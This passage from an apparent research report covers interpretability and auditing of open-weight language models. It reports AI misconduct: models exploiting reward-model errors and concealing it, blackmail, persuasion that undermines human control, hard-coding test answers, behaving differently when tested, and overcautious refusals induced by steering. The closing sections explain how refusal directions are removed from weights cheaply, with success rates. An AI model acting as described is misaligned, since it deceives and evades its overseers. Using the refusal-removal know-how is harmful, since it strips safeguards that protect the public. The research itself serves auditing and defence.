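2 × 27 billion × 25,000 = 1.35 × 10¹⁵ operations

The same H100 finishes this in three to four seconds. Fitting the probe adds almost no time, because it has only 5,121 parameters. The dictionary therefore takes roughly 20,000 times as much computing as the probe. Saving its training activations takes about 5 terabytes, roughly a million times the storage needed for one averaged activation from each of the 500 examples, which is about 5 megabytes.

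The same method gives a rough price for larger jobs:

| Job on a 27-billion-parameter model | Tokens | Operations | H100 time | Cost at $2.74 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One probe | 25,000 | 1.4 × 10¹⁵ | 3 to 4 seconds | under 1 cent |
| One dictionary for one layer | 500 million | 3.0 × 10¹⁹ | 20 hours | $56 |
| One dictionary for each of 64 layers | 500 million | 1.9 × 10²⁰ | 130 hours | $360 |
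| Twelve dictionaries for each of 64 layers | 5 billion | 3.3 × 10²² | 23,000 hours | $63,000 |

Covering all 64 layers costs only about six times as much as covering one, because the model has to process the text only once. This helps explain how someone could train the Qwen3.8 set without a developer's budget. The last row copies the main part of Gemma Scope 2's design, with dictionaries of two sizes and two levels of sparsity at three places in each layer. Even without the transcoders and chat versions, it would require storing about 10 petabytes of activations or running the model again for each batch of dictionaries. A university group could pay for the second or third row out of a small grant, but the fourth is a major project.

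### Why real runs cost more

These estimates don't include failed attempts, and builders often train several dictionaries before they get one they trust. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025), Minder, Dumas and colleagues used a crosscoder to compare the original and chat versions of a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. The standard training method produced many features that seemed to belong only to the chat version but were also present in the original. The team had to train a second crosscoder with a different method to remove most of these false findings.

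Software written for small projects may also run slowly. *Sparse Autoencoder for Qwen 3.5 9B* reports collecting activations at about 5,440 tokens a second. At that speed, the project's 50 million tokens took about two and a half hours, but 500 million would take more than 25. That time doesn't include dictionary training, and the model is a third of the size of the one in the estimate.

Vicentino (2026), in *Qwen3.6-27B Full-Stack TopK SAEs*, trained dictionaries for 11 layers at once on a single processor with 96 gigabytes of memory. To fit them all, Vicentino cut the number of features per dictionary by more than a third and accepted lower quality.

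The amount of text affects the cost most, since both parts of the calculation grow in proportion to it. With 5 billion tokens, the single-layer dictionary would cost about $560. An auditor can save money by stopping the model at the layer of interest, which nearly halves the cost for a layer in the middle.

A probe also costs more than the table suggests, though still only a few dollars, because someone has to rent the processor and load 54 gigabytes of weights before the few seconds of useful work can begin. Writing the labelled examples takes longer than any of the computing, and it requires skill, as the failures of published lie-detection probes showed.

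### Known and unknown behaviour

Whether this difference in cost matters depends on the question. Refusal is a known behaviour, and anyone can collect requests that a model declines and requests that it answers. An attacker therefore needs only the cheapest method to find where the model represents refusal. The same method is enough for an auditor who wants to check whether the model recognises a particular kind of request.

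An auditor looking for undisclosed behaviour in a model has a harder task, because nobody knows what to label and so there are no labelled examples. A dictionary can help, but the auditor must either choose one layer or pay for dictionaries on many, then search thousands of features for something suspicious. Cheap methods therefore give attackers most of what they need, but auditors only part. Public sets of dictionaries reduce this imbalance for the models they cover.

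On the Qwen page, Alibaba prohibits using its set of tools to interfere with a model's capabilities outside scientific research. The ban is unlikely to stop anyone who wants to remove refusals, since the cheaper method does not require the set.

For a narrow question, a dictionary may not give a better answer than a simpler method. *Qwen3.5-4B TopK SAE · Layer 18* reports attempts to improve a small model's results on 50 school maths problems by steering it. One used a handful of dictionary features, and another used a single direction, the average difference between the activations for right and wrong answers. Both corrected some mistakes but introduced new ones. The dictionary features lowered accuracy by 6 to 8 percentage points, while the single direction left it unchanged at its best setting.

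The dictionary did better when the developer used the two signals as rewards in further training. On 100 test problems, the model scored 76% with the dictionary features, 65% with the single direction, and 74% with neither. This is weak evidence, because the tests were small and each method had only one training run, but it suggests that a dictionary can be worth its price when a single direction mixes the wanted property with others, such as answer length or style.

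Paying for a dictionary does not guarantee a complete search either. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* that, under simplifying assumptions, sparse autoencoders generally fail to recover all of a model's true features unless very few features are ever active together.

One of their examples shows how this happens. Suppose a model stores three concepts in two numbers. The first concept has its own number, and the other two push the second number in opposite directions. If the concepts have strengths of 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, the activation is (0.5, 0.2), because the last two partly cancel. The dictionary then gives strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0, so the strongest concept looks weak and the third is missing. An auditor who finds nothing suspicious in a dictionary has therefore learned less than its number of features might suggest.

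Some of the expense may be unnecessary. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, asked whether researchers could work with a model's own neurons, the individual numbers computed inside one part of each layer. They kept only the most active neurons and added a small trained correction. This method predicted the model's output better than transcoders did but rebuilt the activations less accurately.

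In tests on eight public transcoders, the neurons were also at least as good as transcoder features at detecting labelled concepts, but much worse at detecting particular two-word phrases. The text that most strongly activated the chosen transcoder feature contained the right phrase about 76% of the time, while the text that most strongly activated neurons almost never did. An auditor interested in broad concepts might therefore be able to skip some of the training, but one searching for a narrow trigger phrase probably could not.

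### What remains costly for the largest models

All the estimates so far are for a model that fits on one processor, but the largest open models are too big for that. According to *Qwen3.6-27B (Dense, Single-GPU)*, a guide from the computing marketplace Clore, the biggest releases of 2026 need hundreds of gigabytes for their weights and racks of several processors.

At two bytes per parameter, a trillion-parameter model takes up 2 terabytes, so its parameters alone would fill the memory of 25 H100s. H100s usually come in servers of eight, so an auditor would need to rent four servers, at about $88 an hour. Compressing each parameter to half a byte would let the model fit on one server, at about $22 an hour, but it might slightly change the activations that the auditor wants to study.

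Most of these models use a design called mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only a small part of the network. A trillion-parameter model that uses 30 billion parameters per token needs about as much arithmetic as an ordinary 30-billion-parameter model, but it needs enough memory to hold all trillion. This raises the price of a probe from a few dollars to perhaps a hundred, which many outsiders can still afford. A dictionary that needs days of computing on the same servers would cost thousands.

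Labelling the features is another large job. A dictionary for all 64 layers of Qwen3.5-27B has about 5.2 million features, far too many for people to label. A language model can label them instead, but if each feature takes 2,000 tokens of reading, the model must read about 160 million tokens for one layer and about 10 billion for all 64. An auditor can avoid most of this by labelling only the features that become active on suspicious text, but that again requires some idea of where to look.

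Labor is harder to price than computing. Someone has to choose the training text, notice when a dictionary has failed, and check whether a feature's label is accurate. Lieberum and colleagues call the first Gemma Scope a significant engineering challenge, even with Google's computing and staff. A few weeks of a skilled researcher's salary would cost a small group far more than the $56 of computing in the single-layer estimate.

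Public collections of dictionaries offer little help with the largest models. He and colleagues compared the five main ones, including their own and both from Google DeepMind. The largest model covered has 35 billion parameters, less than a twentieth the size of a trillion-parameter model. The comparison did not include dictionaries published singly, so somebody may have released one for a single layer of a much larger model. With only these five collections to draw on, an outsider who wanted to search a trillion-parameter model layer by layer would have to train the dictionaries from scratch.

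## What outside auditors have found with the weights in hand

An auditor who finds nothing wrong with a released model can't easily tell whether the model is sound or the method is weak. Researchers therefore test auditing methods on models in which they have planted a fault, and count how often auditors who don't know about the fault find it. These tests give the best evidence on whether inspecting a model's internals reveals anything that questioning the model would miss.

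### The 2025 auditing game

Anthropic's *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* describes an early test, a game between groups of researchers. One group secretly trained Claude 3.5 Haiku, a closed model, to seek high scores from reward models, which are AIs that grade a chatbot's answers during training. The group made up 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as favouring recipes that contain chocolate. It taught Claude about all 52 and trained it to exploit 47 of them, and Claude then exploited the other five as well. The group also trained Claude never to admit why it behaved this way.

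Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three traced its odd behaviour to errors in reward models and identified the 52 errors. The fourth team, the only one the organisers had denied access to the training data, failed. The successful teams made their main progress by finding the few training documents that described the errors. They could then read the list or ask the model for it.

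The best team needed one researcher and 90 minutes. It gave the model a sentence about an AI with potentially concerning behaviours, looked through the dictionary features it activated, and found one that responded most strongly to the incriminating documents. Anthropic later found that an ordinary search of the training data with the same sentence worked just as well.

The dictionary was more useful when the researchers started from an omelette recipe to which the model had added chocolate. A text search with that recipe found only other recipes, but the features active while the model wrote it included some for reward-model errors. The researchers switched those features on and off and showed that the features caused the model to add chocolate.

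The teams had different levels of access to both the model and the data, so the game doesn't show how much access to the internals helped by itself. The result is still a warning for auditors of open-weight models, who rarely have the training data and so are in much the same position as the team that lost.

### AuditBench

Four teams and one model are too few to compare methods. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) replaced the human teams with an AI agent and the single model with 56.

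The researchers made copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, and planted one of 14 behaviours in each. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in almost any conversation. Others depend on the context. One model subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gives nothing but praise to researchers from Anthropic while treating everyone else normally.

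Sheshadri and colleagues planted each of the 14 behaviours in two ways, by training on example conversations or on invented documents that describe the behaviour. They then used two methods to train the models not to confess, which gave 56 models in all. They report that models trained on documents confessed on about 51% of test prompts before this training, and on about 2% after the more effective method.

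The investigating agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the model in all 13 configurations and had an extra tool in 12 of them. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any was right. The team ran every configuration 16 times on every model, for about 11,600 runs in all.

The black-box tools let the agent prompt the model in unusual ways, by writing the opening words of the model's answer, having the model write the user's next message, or having it continue a text with no chat format. In the "scaffolded" versions of these tools, a second AI model wrote a varied set of prompts and ran them all, which spared the agent much of the prompting work.

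The white-box tools included steering, a feature dictionary, and the logit lens, which shows the words that rank highest partway through a model's calculation. They also included an activation oracle, a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words.

| What the agent had in addition to chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Text completion, scaffolded | 58.0% |
| User messages written by the model, scaffolded | 53.2% |
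| Control of the answer's opening, scaffolded | 51.6% |
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| The same three tools without scaffolding | 34.5 to 35.0% |
| Results from Petri, an automated testing agent | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The five white-box tools helped most on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, raising the success rate from 40.2% to an average of 46.9%. They made almost no difference on models that had the same weaker training but had learned from conversations. On models with the stronger training against confessing, they lowered the success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. Dictionaries and the logit lens gave little benefit on any type of model.

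The hardest group was the models that had learned from conversations and had the stronger training against confessing. No tool raised the success rate on these models by more than 2.1 points.

The agent also audited a model with a hidden bias against AI regulation. It identified the bias in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in eight with the dictionary. The dictionary helped because the active features concerned AI governance and criticism of government, so the agent could ask about those topics. But the agent did better with other tools, succeeding in 14 runs with the activation oracle and in 15 with each of two scaffolded black-box tools.

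None of the white-box tools helped with the model that praised Anthropic's researchers. But when the scaffolded tool had the model write the user's messages, the model invented users who worked at Anthropic. The agent followed this up and found the favouritism in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on how the team had planted it.

### Evidence that the agent failed to use

Sheshadri and colleagues also checked whether each tool's output contained useful evidence, regardless of what the agent did with it. Often the output contained useful evidence but the agent still failed. They call this the tool-to-agent gap.

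Sometimes the agent ignored the tool. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never used it. In other cases, the tool misled the agent. Steering towards honesty often made models claim faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on these.

The agent also failed to draw the right conclusion from good evidence. One model cheated at programming by writing the expected test answers into its code. The dictionary produced features about the input and output formats of programming contests, which was a strong clue, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

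A more capable agent might do better, since Claude Haiku 4.5 is well behind the best models of late 2026. Even so, researchers can't judge an auditing tool only by whether its output contains the answer, because somebody also has to recognise it.

*AuditBench*'s steering tool did badly, but *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports better results from a new version that uses different training examples and applies the direction differently. On the 28 models that had learned from documents, it raised the success rate to between 83 and 91%, compared with 42 to 44% for an agent without steering. Scaffolded text completion did about as well on the same models, at 82.6 to 86.6%. The comparison leaves out the 28 models that had learned from conversations, on which nearly every tool had done poorly.

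In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained hundreds of copies of Llama to have known behaviours, then trained one small add-on that makes each copy describe its own behaviour. An auditor can attach the add-on to an unfamiliar copy and ask the copy what is unusual about its behaviour. With this tool, the *AuditBench* agent succeeded 59% of the time, against 53% with the next-best tool and 44% with the best earlier white-box tool in the same comparison. *AuditBench* itself gives 58.0% for its best tool, so the real lead may be very small.

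The same team tested the add-on with an open rebuild of the model from the auditing game. The model's answers included admissions of two of its 52 behaviours without the add-on and 16 with it. None of the answers mentioned the aim behind the behaviours, which was to get high scores from reward models.

The add-on is better at finding recent changes to a known model than faults in a new one. When Shenoy and colleagues planted a behaviour in a copy after training the add-on, 22 to 26% of the answers described it. When the behaviour was already in the model they started from, only 8 to 10% described it. The add-on also raises false alarms. It reported deliberate underperformance in 15.8% of answers from models that didn't underperform on purpose, compared with 33% of answers from two similar models that did.

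All these scores depend on how well the test models hide their secrets. *How to train your model organism* (2026) compared models with planted biases and found that black-box audits succeeded much more often when the model openly stated its bias (a correlation of 0.79). A model that concealed its aims well would probably be harder to detect by questioning than most of the test models.

### Three kinds of secret

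White-box methods worked best in part of an earlier experiment. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a piece of information while denying that they had it. One model gave hints about a secret word that it would not say. Another obeyed an encoded instruction in its prompt without revealing it. A third tailored its advice to the user's gender but denied knowing it. A smaller language model acted as the auditor and had to guess each secret.

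Black-box tools worked best for finding the instruction and the user's gender. The auditor got the right answer more than 90% of the time by controlling the start of a reply or having the model write the user's side of the conversation. The logit lens and feature dictionaries worked best for finding the secret word. Training had strongly suppressed the English word, so the model rarely produced it, but signs of it remained in the activations. But the black-box results for the secret word improved notably when the researchers asked for it in another language.

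The white-box tools did worse than one might expect because a model can refuse a direct question without using the secret, and then its activations contain no trace of it. To read a secret from the activations, an auditor first has to give the model a task that requires the secret.

The word "black-box" is slightly misleading in these experiments. Anyone who runs a model on their own machine can write the start of its answer, generate the user's messages or drop the chat format. A company that offers a closed model through an API can block these techniques, and Cywiński and colleagues describe some of them as non-standard forms of access. So although reading activations has added less than its supporters hoped, an auditor who has the weights can always use the most successful black-box tools.

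### Censorship in Qwen and DeepSeek

Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones, since the training that creates them is so narrow. Chinese open-weight models are a more realistic test because their developers trained them to censor political topics.

In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) asked two Qwen3 models, with 32 billion and 8 billion parameters, 90 questions on 12 topics, including the Tiananmen Square protests, Falun Gong and the treatment of Uyghurs. The researchers scored the answers against more than 1,500 facts they had collected from an uncensored model. The models often gave false answers but sometimes gave correct ones, so they had at least some of the knowledge.

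The team then tried to bring out more of it. Ten answers per question from the smaller model originally covered 26% of the facts. After the researchers fine-tuned it on examples of honesty unrelated to the censored topics, its answers covered 73%. The extra facts must already have been in the model, because the fine-tuning examples didn't contain them.

Two black-box methods also worked well. One dropped the chat format, and the other placed a series of truthful answers on other topics before the question. Both also worked on three much larger models, DeepSeek-R1-0528, MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3.5-397B. The team did not try steering or fine-tuning on those three because of their size.

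The researchers also tested ways to detect false answers automatically. The simplest was to show the censored model its own answer as if another model had written it, and ask whether it was accurate. This worked almost as well as asking an uncensored model. Probes did nearly as well on the smaller Qwen model but were less accurate on the larger one. The researchers trained the probes on 306 pairs of prompts unrelated to Chinese politics, so the result suggests that the models' activations carry some general sign of whether a statement is true.

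The team also used a feature dictionary to look for the censored facts. A few features seemed informative, but most only reflected the words in the text, and they found no evidence that the dictionary helped.

### Looking for differences between models

Jiralerspong and Bricken looked for differences between models without naming any in advance, whereas the researchers in the censorship study knew what they were looking for. They compared Qwen3-8B with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, and gpt-oss-20b with a small DeepSeek model. For each pair, Jiralerspong and Bricken trained a crosscoder, a dictionary that covers two models at once, and reserved part of it for features that only one model could use.

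With the crosscoder, the researchers found a feature in Qwen for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Qwen normally refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square, but it produced something like propaganda when they strengthened the feature and gave a more truthful answer when they weakened it. They found a similar feature in the DeepSeek model, although this is weak confirmation because DeepSeek built that model on Qwen3-8B. They also found a feature in Llama for American exceptionalism, which made the model assert American superiority.

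Earlier work had led the researchers to expect political features, but they also found an unexpected feature in gpt-oss that controls refusals on copyright grounds. When they strengthened it, the model refused to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich, citing copyright. When they weakened it, the model stopped refusing requests for copyrighted texts but mostly invented the text instead of reciting it.

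The crosscoder found the copyright feature without anyone specifying it in advance, which is what advocates of dictionaries hope for. But finding the interesting features took several rounds of filtering, because most of those assigned to one model did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend using the method as a first screening and testing its results separately.

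A crosscoder can also compare a model before and after chat training to show what this last stage of the developer's training added. Minder and colleagues trained a second, more reliable crosscoder on Gemma and found features for false information and personal questions, as well as several refusal features that responded to different kinds of request.

### The Kimi K3 audit

Many independent audits do not look inside the model. In *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*, Agarwal (2026) tested Moonshot's 2.8-trillion-parameter model for Anzen Research two weeks after its release. The audit was entirely black-box, but Agarwal made good use of the open weights.

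Agarwal ran the model in two ways. The first was through Moonshot's own service, with the company's filter active and the model's written reasoning switched on. The second was through another company, Together, which hosted the official weights without the filter, and this time the reasoning was off. The results were very different:

| Test | Moonshot's service | Official weights at Together |
|---|---|---|
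| Blackmail in a fictional scenario | 4% | 22 to 26% |
| Honesty score under pressure (maximum 1) | 0.94 | 0.508 |
| Attempts at persuasion that would undermine human control | 7% | 95% |

An auditor who tested only Moonshot's service would have thought the model much safer than the downloadable weights are. Moonshot's filter also made the model look overcautious, because it blocked many harmless questions and the blocks looked like refusals by the model. Without the filter, the model refused only 4% of harmless prompts and 86.5% of unsafe ones.

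Agarwal changed the filter and the reasoning at the same time, so the comparison can't show which caused the differences. The audit's appendix also labels the 22 to 26% as the range across both set-ups, which contradicts the main text. A second auditor could settle both points, because the weights and most of the test records are public.

The same audit shows how outside testers depend on closed companies. Agarwal used OpenAI's models for comparison and to grade answers. After the tests of biological knowledge, OpenAI revoked the account's key for "prohibitive biological use". Moonshot can't revoke access for someone who has downloaded K3.

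### Does the model know it is being tested?

K3 often wrote that it was in a test, including in 91% of runs of the blackmail scenario on the unfiltered weights. Agarwal read 100 reasoning records by hand and found that K3 named the test in 42 of them. This makes the other results harder to trust, because a model that detects a test might behave differently in real use.

A black-box auditor can count these remarks but can't detect awareness that the model leaves unstated. With open weights, researchers can use probes to look for it. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) trained probes on 35 open-weight models from seven families and found a strong signal that separated test prompts from ordinary use. Adding the direction of that signal to one layer of three of the models barely changed their behaviour, so the researchers needed to intervene at several layers to learn whether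 the signal affected what the models did.

A probe that separates test prompts from other prompts may have learned only what test questions usually look like. Detecting whether a model has concluded that it is being tested is harder. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) attempted this with a specially trained model that emitted a marker as a sign of its awareness, and used ten probes to predict when the marker would appear. The best probe had a median score of 0.661 across four sets of prompts, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Several of the others did no better than chance.

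Open releases can also help researchers find out where this awareness comes from. The developer of the Olmo 3 models published versions from different stages of training, and *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) compares four of them, from the original pretrained model to one trained for reasoning. Outside researchers could not make this comparison for a closed model.

### The case against dictionaries

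Google DeepMind has paid for the largest public dictionaries, but its interpretability team has become one of the method's more prominent critics. In 2025 the team reported negative results from using sparse autoencoders on practical tasks. That December, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that the team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models. It now starts with a safety problem and measures whether a method helps solve it.

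The audits give critics plenty of support. Dictionaries added little in *AuditBench* and nothing measurable in the censorship study, where simple probes did useful work. *Who's the Evil Twin?* (Balappanawar, Vattikuti and colleagues, 2025) reported similar results with small open-weight models. In one round, the auditors had to find a model trained to promote Tide, a detergent brand. A crosscoder's features were too noisy to help, and several other white-box methods also failed. Chatting with the model worked better once the auditors had a hint about which subjects to raise.

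An auditor also can't assume a feature is absent just because the crosscoder didn't find it. Jiralerspong and Bricken trained the same crosscoder three times from different random starting points. The broad Communist Party feature appeared every time, but the American exceptionalism feature appeared in only two runs, so an auditor who did just one could have missed it. Crosscoders with smaller reserved sections also missed some of the narrower political features, such as one about Taiwan's sovereignty.

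Someone who controls a model's weights can sometimes make an inspection tool give misleading results, so a clean result is weaker evidence if the model's supplier had a reason to hide something.

Still, probes can't replace dictionaries entirely, because nobody would have labelled examples of copyright refusals in gpt-oss without first suspecting that they were worth studying. So an auditor with a specific question should start with prompting and a probe. A dictionary is worth trying afterwards, as a source of ideas to test in other ways.

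### Reading activations as text

Newer tools try to avoid the long lists of features that confused the *AuditBench* agent. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) points out that the outputs of older tools, including sparse autoencoders, still need a lot of interpretation, and presents an alternative that produces ordinary sentences.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how a natural language autoencoder works. One language model turns an activation into a written description, and a second model tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. The researchers train the two together without supplying labels, and a description scores well only if it contains enough information for the second model to rebuild the activation. A sparse autoencoder uses the same idea,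 but with a list of features instead of a paragraph of text.

Anthropic has used the tool on its own closed models. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of May and June*, the tool revealed during the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6 that the model sometimes represented a situation as a test without saying so. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* reports that, in the same research, the tool's descriptions indicated that Claude recognised a test on 26% of problems in a well-known coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% of real conversations. These figures measure what the tool wrote, and a fluent description can still be wrong.

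Tools of this kind may become more important as models write down less of their reasoning. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without spelling out the steps, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Lindsey concludes that it has become more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitoring methods that read a model's activations directly.

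Outsiders can use some related methods on open-weight models. Anthropic's Jacobian lens, for example, lists the concepts that a model represents partway through its calculation. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (*Circuits Updates*, 2026) present an improved version, with public code and a demonstration on Qwen3.6-27B. They describe the results as preliminary.

### Open models as stand-ins for closed ones

Much of this research uses open models partly in the hope of learning about closed ones too, and the methods do seem to carry over. Researchers have used dictionaries, steering and text-based tools on both kinds of model, and they rebuilt the auditing game, first run on Claude, on the open model Llama. The best black-box methods for uncensoring a small Qwen model also worked on models more than ten times as large.

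Specific findings are less likely to apply to other models. Sheshadri and colleagues caution that their main results come from a single base model and that the tools might rank differently on another. Even with that one base model, their four types of training produced very different results.

There is some evidence that different models represent a concept in comparable ways. Jiralerspong and Bricken took a direction for flattery from Llama, translated it with their crosscoder, and added the result to Qwen, which then produced flattery in much the same style. But the translation required activations from both models, and an outsider can't get those from a closed model.

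An open model from a developer of closed models might be a closer stand-in for those models. The crosscoder found a feature in gpt-oss that makes the model claim to be ChatGPT, which suggests that OpenAI's open and closed models share some training. This doesn't show that ChatGPT refuses copyright requests by the same mechanism as gpt-oss. An outsider can form that hypothesis by studying gpt-oss, but only OpenAI, or someone it gives access to, can test it.

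## Removing refusals by editing a model's internals

Refusal is easier to locate inside a model than hidden behaviour, because examples of it are easy to collect. In 2024 researchers used such examples to show that refusal in many open-weight models depends largely on a single direction in the activations. Without that direction, the models answered most of the harmful requests their developers had trained them to refuse. Removing it from the weights, an edit often called abliteration, can cost less than $5, and people have since uploaded thousands of models with their refusals removed.

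### One direction in 13 chat models

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma and Llama families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. In each model, they compared the average activations for harmful and harmless instructions to find a direction that separated the two. To test whether the models used this direction, they added it in some tests and erased it in others.

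When they added it, the models refused harmless requests. One Gemma model declined to list three benefits of yoga because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". When they erased it, models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests refused far fewer of them and wrote unsafe answers.

Erasing a direction works like steering, but with a strength that exactly cancels how much of that direction the activation contains. In the earlier two-number example, adding 5 times the sea direction turned the activation (4, −3) into (7, 1). To erase the direction, we measure how far (7, 1) points along it, which is 5, and subtract 5 times the direction. This gives (4, −3) again, which scores 0 for the sea. Anything at right angles to the sea direction is unchanged. An activation with thousands of numbers has thousands of other directions, so a model can lose one and still write code or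 translate much as before.

A simple explanation for the effect is that refusal training gives a model something like a switch. When a request resembles those the model learned to decline, some layers write a signal along the refusal direction, and later layers respond to it by producing a refusal. Without that signal, the model answers the request as it would any other, using knowledge that refusal training did not remove.

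The edit needs no retraining because each layer's weights determine the numbers it adds to the residual stream. Someone who has the weights can change them directly so that no layer adds anything along the refusal direction. Arditi and colleagues show that this has exactly the same effect as erasing the direction every time the model runs. The edit takes one calculation on the existing weights, whereas fine-tuning adjusts them step by step and usually requires a set of harmful answers to imitate. The researchers put the computing cost at under $5 for a model with 70 billion parameters.

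They also tested some of the edited models on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard benchmark. The Qwen models complied with 78 to 84% of them. The Llama 2 models were tested with and without Meta's system prompt, a set of standing instructions that comes before the user's message. They complied with 4 to 23% of the requests with the prompt and 61 to 80% without it. The higher figures are more realistic for an open-weight model, since people who run their own copy choose its system prompt.

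The refusal direction may also explain some jailbreaks. Researchers had already found strings of apparent nonsense that make a model comply when added to a harmful request. Arditi and colleagues tested only one such string on one model, the smallest Qwen, and found that it strongly suppressed the refusal direction, so that the activations looked like those for a harmless request.

They named the direction after its effect, but say it might represent "harm" or "danger", or something with no simple name. They also describe the work as proof that such a direction exists, and warn that the finding may not apply to larger or later models.

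### Success rates on newer models

Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, measured the effect on Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model with ordinary refusal training. The attack success rate rose from 13% to 85% on one set of harmful requests, from 5% to 97% on a second, and from 7% to 97% on a third. A separate language model judged whether each answer was harmful.

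These figures overstate how many requests a single edited model would answer, because the researchers made 96 versions of the edit and counted a request as answered if any version answered it. An attacker who tests a few versions first would still come close to these figures. On copies of the model with added defences, ten versions chosen in advance achieved on average 85% of the success rate of all 96.

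Llama 3.1 was released in 2024, and developers may have improved their safety training since. The developer of one removal method reported that older models lose their refusals easily but direction-based editing often fails on the latest ones. Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, tested this on five pairs of models, each made up of an older model and one the same developer released 9 to 23 months later. Young edited all ten models, gave them 972 harmful prompts that had not been used to choose the edits, and had a language model count the refusals.

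| Release pair | Refused before editing, older → newer | Refused after direction-based editing, older → newer | Change after editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 77% → 90% | 31% → 42% | +11 points |
| Gemma | 88% → 89% | 61% → 66% | +5 points |
| OLMo | 83% → 84% | 21% → 58% | +37 points |
| Mistral Small | 56% → 74% | 14% → 13% | −1 point |
| Small Qwen models | 72% → 88% | 25% → 42% | +17 points |

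The percentages after editing are averages over the three or four direction-based methods that Young used on each pair. They show no uniform trend. The newer OLMo model kept many more of its refusals than the older one, while the newer Mistral model kept slightly fewer. The newer Qwen and Mistral models also refused more before editing, which may explain part of their refusal rates afterwards.

Young also tried a method that does not depend on finding a refusal direction. Across model pairs, the newer release ranged from 26 points fewer refusals than the older one to 34 points more. The OLMo releases, which had the largest increase under direction-based editing, barely differed. A release that seems to resist one kind of edit may therefore be no harder to strip of refusals with another.

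The study has several limits. Young ran each edit on the larger models only once. When he repeated the edits on the two small models with a different random starting point, the share of refusals that remained changed by a median of 9 points and by as much as 25. He estimated this variation in two ways, and only the OLMo increase stood out from it under both. Nobody checked the language model's labels by hand. The newer Gemma model kept 49 points more refusal than the older one on 200 requests for malicious code that Young had compiled himself, but 7 points less on the 772 prompts from public collections. The paired models also differ in size and design, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of better safety training.

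The table probably makes the newer models look more resistant than they are, because Young gave every edit the same limited search and rejected any edit that changed the model too much by one quick measure. In his tests, the newer Qwen and OLMo models kept more of their refusals than their predecessors did. But other people had already published stripped copies of some of the same models, and four of the eight copies that Young tested refused less than his best version. A copy of the newer Qwen model refused 1.4% of the prompts, compared with 14% for his best version, and a copy of the newer OLMo model refused 0.7%, compared with 10.8%. Both copies scored within about a point of the originals on tests of ability.

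A missing refusal doesn't always mean a harmful answer. A second classifier labeled as harmful about 75% of the larger edited models' responses that did not count as refusals. This figure doesn't measure whether the answers would be of practical use to an attacker.

### A trillion parameters

The models in Young's study have at most about 32 billion parameters. In *Not All Refusals Are Equal*, Hadetskyi, Pasquini and Sorokin (2026) edited Moonshot's Kimi K2, which has about a trillion. They also aimed to be more selective, removing only refusals about cybersecurity, because their employer, the security company Cracken AI, wanted a model for authorised attacks on computer systems.

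On the team's own prompts, the edit reduced refusals of cybersecurity requests from 100% to 7%. The model still refused every request for explicit content, 88% of requests for misinformation and 75% of those about violence. But refusals also fell from 100% to 56% for requests about illegal goods and from 100% to 44% for those about privacy violations.

The results were much weaker on prompts from public collections:

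| Type of request (public prompts) | Refused before | Refused after |
|---|---|---|
| Cybercrime | 88% | 51% |
| Misinformation | 98% | 74% |
| Harassment and bullying | 88% | 74% |
| Chemical and biological | 100% | 88% |
| Copyright | 50% | 40% |
| Other illegal activities | 91% | 85% |

Hadetskyi and colleagues offer a likely reason for the difference between 7% and 51%. The edited model complied less readily as requests became less similar to those they had used to find the direction. They also counted refusals by searching for stock phrases such as "I cannot", which can miss a politely worded refusal or misclassify a warning. The 51% probably better indicates how the model would treat an unfamiliar request about cybercrime. Even so, the result shows that a model's size doesn't prevent this kind of edit.

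Kimi K2 was one of 24 models from ten developers in the study, which took about 600 GPU-hours. Size did not predict how many refusals a model lost. Kimi K2 lost 23 points across all the public prompts, but Mistral Large, about an eighth of its size, lost none. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B lost 39 points, while the larger Qwen3-14B lost about one. The team considers the type of safety training the best predictor, but developers tend to use one type for a whole family of models, so its effect is hard to separate from that of a developer's other choices. The team also notes that other methods can remove refusals from the models that resisted, but that they do so in every domain.

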